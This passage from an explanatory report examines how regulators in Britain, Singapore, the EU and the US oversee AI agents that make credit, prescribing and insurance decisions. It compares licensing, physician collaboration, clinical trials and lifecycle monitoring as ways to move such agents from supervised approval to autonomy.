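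The scheme helps firms produce evidence, but they remain responsible for deciding whether to release a system. The FCA has said it would rather rely on existing rules than add new ones for AI. In October 2026, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collected examples of good and poor practice, partly from Live Testing. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises the main advice, which is that firms should make senior managers personally responsible for AI systems before deployment, stress-test the systems and plan for failure. In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

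The FCA also intends to extend its incident-reporting rules to serious AI failures and near misses. This could help reveal errors too rare for one firm to detect. The example lender would need five years to process 30,000 applications, but 60 lenders that size would process that many in a month. Reports from all of them could reveal a new kind of forgery much sooner. But to estimate how often agents miss it, the FCA would also need to know how many applications each agent had handled, and one agent's results might not apply to another.

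Most British firms do not yet seem to let agents decide alone. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published its AI guidelines on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and every kind of AI, and each institution decides how to meet them in proportion to its risks. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that AI systems used for credit decisions will need stricter controls, and that institutions should consider a system's autonomy when assessing its risk.

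The guidelines give institutions until October 2027 to inventory their AI systems and be able to assess the risks, and another year to put testing, monitoring and human control in place. If a vendor's system remains too risky, the institution should consider limiting, suspending or replacing it. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026), MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance agents need. A bank starting a probation today therefore has to choose its own gates and may have to revise them later.

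### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, unless they only detect fraud. This category does not include lending to companies, so an agent that assessed only the finances of the bakery owner's company probably would not be covered. An agent that assessed her as a sole trader could be.

The developer of a high-risk system must state the system's accuracy and test it against measures and thresholds set in advance, which resembles requiring an agent to pass a test before it decides alone. For credit scoring, though, the developer normally checks its own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to agree that the threshold is strict enough.

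The Act requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, recognise their own tendency to trust it too much, override its decisions and stop it. It does not require them to approve every decision. A lender could meet these duties at the approval stage or with retrospective review, as long as its reviewers can intervene in practice. It would be hard to argue that they can if the agent sends refusals within seconds and officers read a few of them a week later.

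The lender must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for a probation that judges the agent's decisions by whether borrowers repay. If the bakery stops paying in the third year, the lender will need the record of the original decision to learn from the default, so it should keep the logs for the life of the loan, within the limits of privacy law.

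These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which can include medical devices. Under EU data protection law, which already applies, people generally have the right to contest a fully automated credit decision about them and have a person intervene.

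### When a prescribing agent is a medical device

In the US, software meant to diagnose or treat disease can be a medical device. The law exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can examine the basis for the advice and don't have to rely mainly on the advice. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify.

A prescribing agent's legal position may therefore change during its probation. At the approval stage, its developer can argue that the agent only advises a physician. The developer can no longer make that argument once the agent sends prescriptions without a physician's approval. Nolla's acne system may not qualify for the exemption even at the approval stage, because it assesses photographs of patients' faces.

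A developer usually needs the FDA's permission to sell a device unless the device is low-risk. The FDA has no single accuracy requirement. The evidence for IDx-DR, an eye-screening system, included a trial with its own thresholds. A prescribing agent would need different measures, such as how often it renews a drug that a patient should stop taking. The developer pays for the studies and, after release, must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused.

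Law professor Sara Gerke argues in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Paper* that Doctronic's system may be a device that should have gone through FDA review before its Utah pilot began. She also argues that federal law requires a "practitioner licensed by law" to authorise a refill, which she interprets as a licensed human. The University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal* reports that she and her co-authors also ask whether AI prescribing is "misbranding", an offence with possible civil or criminal penalties. Federal law applies that term to dispensing a drug without a valid prescription, so pharmacies could be at risk as well as Doctronic.

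The device argument seems stronger, because a system that decides whether a patient should continue a drug is hard to describe as merely administrative. Doctronic could answer the argument about prescribers by pointing to the doctor named on each renewal. That is a good answer while physicians approve every request, but it becomes much weaker in the later phases, when the named doctor may never have considered the patient.

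A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system count as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. Gerke says the FDA has taken no action against the Utah pilot. This doesn't make the pilot lawful, and the agency could still intervene after thousands of patients depend on it. A company planning an autonomous stage should ask the FDA for its view before the approval stage ends.

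FDA permission normally applies to a particular version of a device, which is awkward for software that changes often. Developers can therefore include a predetermined change control plan in their application. The plan describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes without applying again, as long as the new version passes the tests.

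A company that retrains its own model on new patient records could describe that process in advance, but one that rents a language model would find it much harder to describe what its supplier will release next year. The plan also can't cover every expansion. For example, adding insulin to a system cleared for blood-pressure tablets would probably need a new review, because the possible harm is different.

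### Laws against automated denials

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars a health insurer's AI system from denying, delaying or reducing care as medically unnecessary. A licensed clinician must make that decision. The system must take account of the patient's own circumstances, not just group data. The insurer must review the system's performance periodically, and state regulators can inspect it.

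An insurer's agent can therefore never leave the approval stage for denials, however accurate it becomes. The explicit ban doesn't mention approvals. This difference makes sense in insurance, where a wrong approval costs the insurer money but a wrong denial may leave a patient untreated. The same rule would be a poor one for prescribing, where a wrong approval can cause a fatal bleed.

If the agent approves the easy requests and passes the rest to a clinician, she knows that it declined to approve each request she sees, which may make her more willing to deny them. The insurer could mix in some requests that the agent would have approved and measure how often she denies those. California's law doesn't require this, and it sets no minimum time for a review. Arizona goes further by requiring a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement, but a regulator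 would still need evidence, such as review times or planted errors, to tell whether the director had done so.

### Licensing and its alternatives

Neither device law, which was written for products, nor licensing law, which was written for people, is a good fit for an agent that practises medicine. In its slides for the medical licensing board, Utah lists four possible long-term regulatory models and asks the board to help evaluate them. The slides describe each model in a line or two and don't assign costs or liability. Most of the answers in the table below are inferences from how similar arrangements work for people and devices. The exception is liability under a licence, for which Bressman and colleagues have made a specific proposal.

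| Model | What the agent would have to show | Who would probably pay for the evidence | Who would probably be liable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician collaboration | Enough to persuade a physician to supervise it | The clinic, through the physician's time | The physician and the clinic |
| Licensing | Training that satisfies the FDA, then good supervised work in a "digital residency" that the state monitors | The developer for the evaluation, and the hospital for supervision | The supervising clinician and institution at first, then increasingly the developer |
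| Clinical trials | Good results in a structured, monitored trial | The developer or a public funder | The trial's sponsor and the clinicians who run it |
| Lifecycle management | Acceptable results for as long as it is in use | The developer, and the clinics that collect the data | Whoever the contracts and courts decide |

Physician collaboration would change the least. The agent would work under a doctor, as some nurse practitioners and physician assistants do, and a licensed person would remain responsible for the prescriptions. This would also partly answer Gerke's objection about prescribers.

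But one agent can produce far more work than one assistant. If it handles 10,000 renewals a month and a doctor spends two minutes on each, the reviews take 333 hours, about two full-time jobs. A clinic that can't afford this will check only a sample, so the doctor will be responsible for thousands of decisions she hasn't seen. If the state also protects her from discipline for relying on the agent, as Utah does in Doctronic's pilot, she has less reason to look closely.

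Licensing comes closest to formal probation. A regulator could restrict the agent to certain drugs, extend the list as evidence accumulates and suspend the licence after serious errors. Hospitals would not each have to repeat the same basic tests. Under Bressman and colleagues' proposal, developers' liability would also grow with the agent's autonomy, which gives them a reason to be cautious about asking for more.

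The comparison with doctors no longer holds once the licence is granted. A licensed agent could treat patients across the country within days, so a bad licensing decision could affect far more people than it would with one doctor. A suspended doctor's colleagues can take over, but suspending a widely used agent could leave a million people waiting for refills, which might make a regulator hesitate. A supplier can also replace the model behind the agent, so the licence would have to apply to a specific version and specify which changes require another test. Each hospital would still need a short silent trial of its own, because the Epic sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals.

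The residency's cost is another difficulty. At $20 a case, supervising 1,250 cases would cost a hospital $25,000, and under Bressman and colleagues' proposal the hospital and its clinicians would also be liable during that period. Yet much of the benefit would go to the developer, which could use the results to win more autonomy for its agent everywhere. Hospitals could reasonably ask the developer to pay for supervision and insure them against claims. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, helps hospitals pay to train human residents, but it's unclear whether anyone would do the same for software. Utah's slides list reimbursement as a question that needs study.

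Clinical trials would provide the best evidence of whether patients do better. Researchers could randomly assign patients to the agent or to ordinary care and follow everyone in both groups, including people who never contact the company again. An ethics committee would review the plan, and independent monitors could stop the trial. However, trials are expensive, and the developer may replace the agent before the trial ends. Even a large trial can miss rare harms, as the Kenyan estimate of more than 100,000 patients suggests. Participants may also have little protection if they are injured, because US federal research rules generally require researchers in riskier studies to say whether compensation is available, but not to provide it.

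Lifecycle management addresses software that changes. Utah's version would monitor drift, bias and harm to patients for as long as the agent was in use. It would suit an agent already supported by good evidence. But without a strict test at the start, patients would bear the risk while the regulator collected data. Small clinics might also struggle to report outcomes, so the evidence would come mostly from large hospitals.

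The models can be combined. For prescribing, a regulator could sensibly require a trial for each group of drugs with similar risks, grant a restricted licence to the version that passed, and then continue monitoring it, with new tests after major changes. Low-risk renewals might need only a short comparison with ordinary care, while blood thinners would need a larger trial and a longer period of physician approval. The developer could pay into a fund that the regulator uses to hire evaluators, so that the developer finances the evidence without choosing who judges it.

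The state would still have to decide who issues the licence. In Utah's dispute over Doctronic, the medical licensing board argued that it was best placed to judge whether refills met the standard of care, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The state's AI office made that judgement itself, replying that the system was operating safely at that standard. The law firm thinks similar disputes may arise in Arizona, Delaware and Texas.

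Both bodies have an interest in the result. The AI office wants its pilots to succeed, while many board members belong to professions whose work the agent could take over. The board knows more about medicine, and the office probably knows more about software. They could agree on the pass marks and the definition of a serious error before the first patient enrols, then have independent reviewers judge the cases. If the agent failed, neither body could promote it without publicly changing the test.
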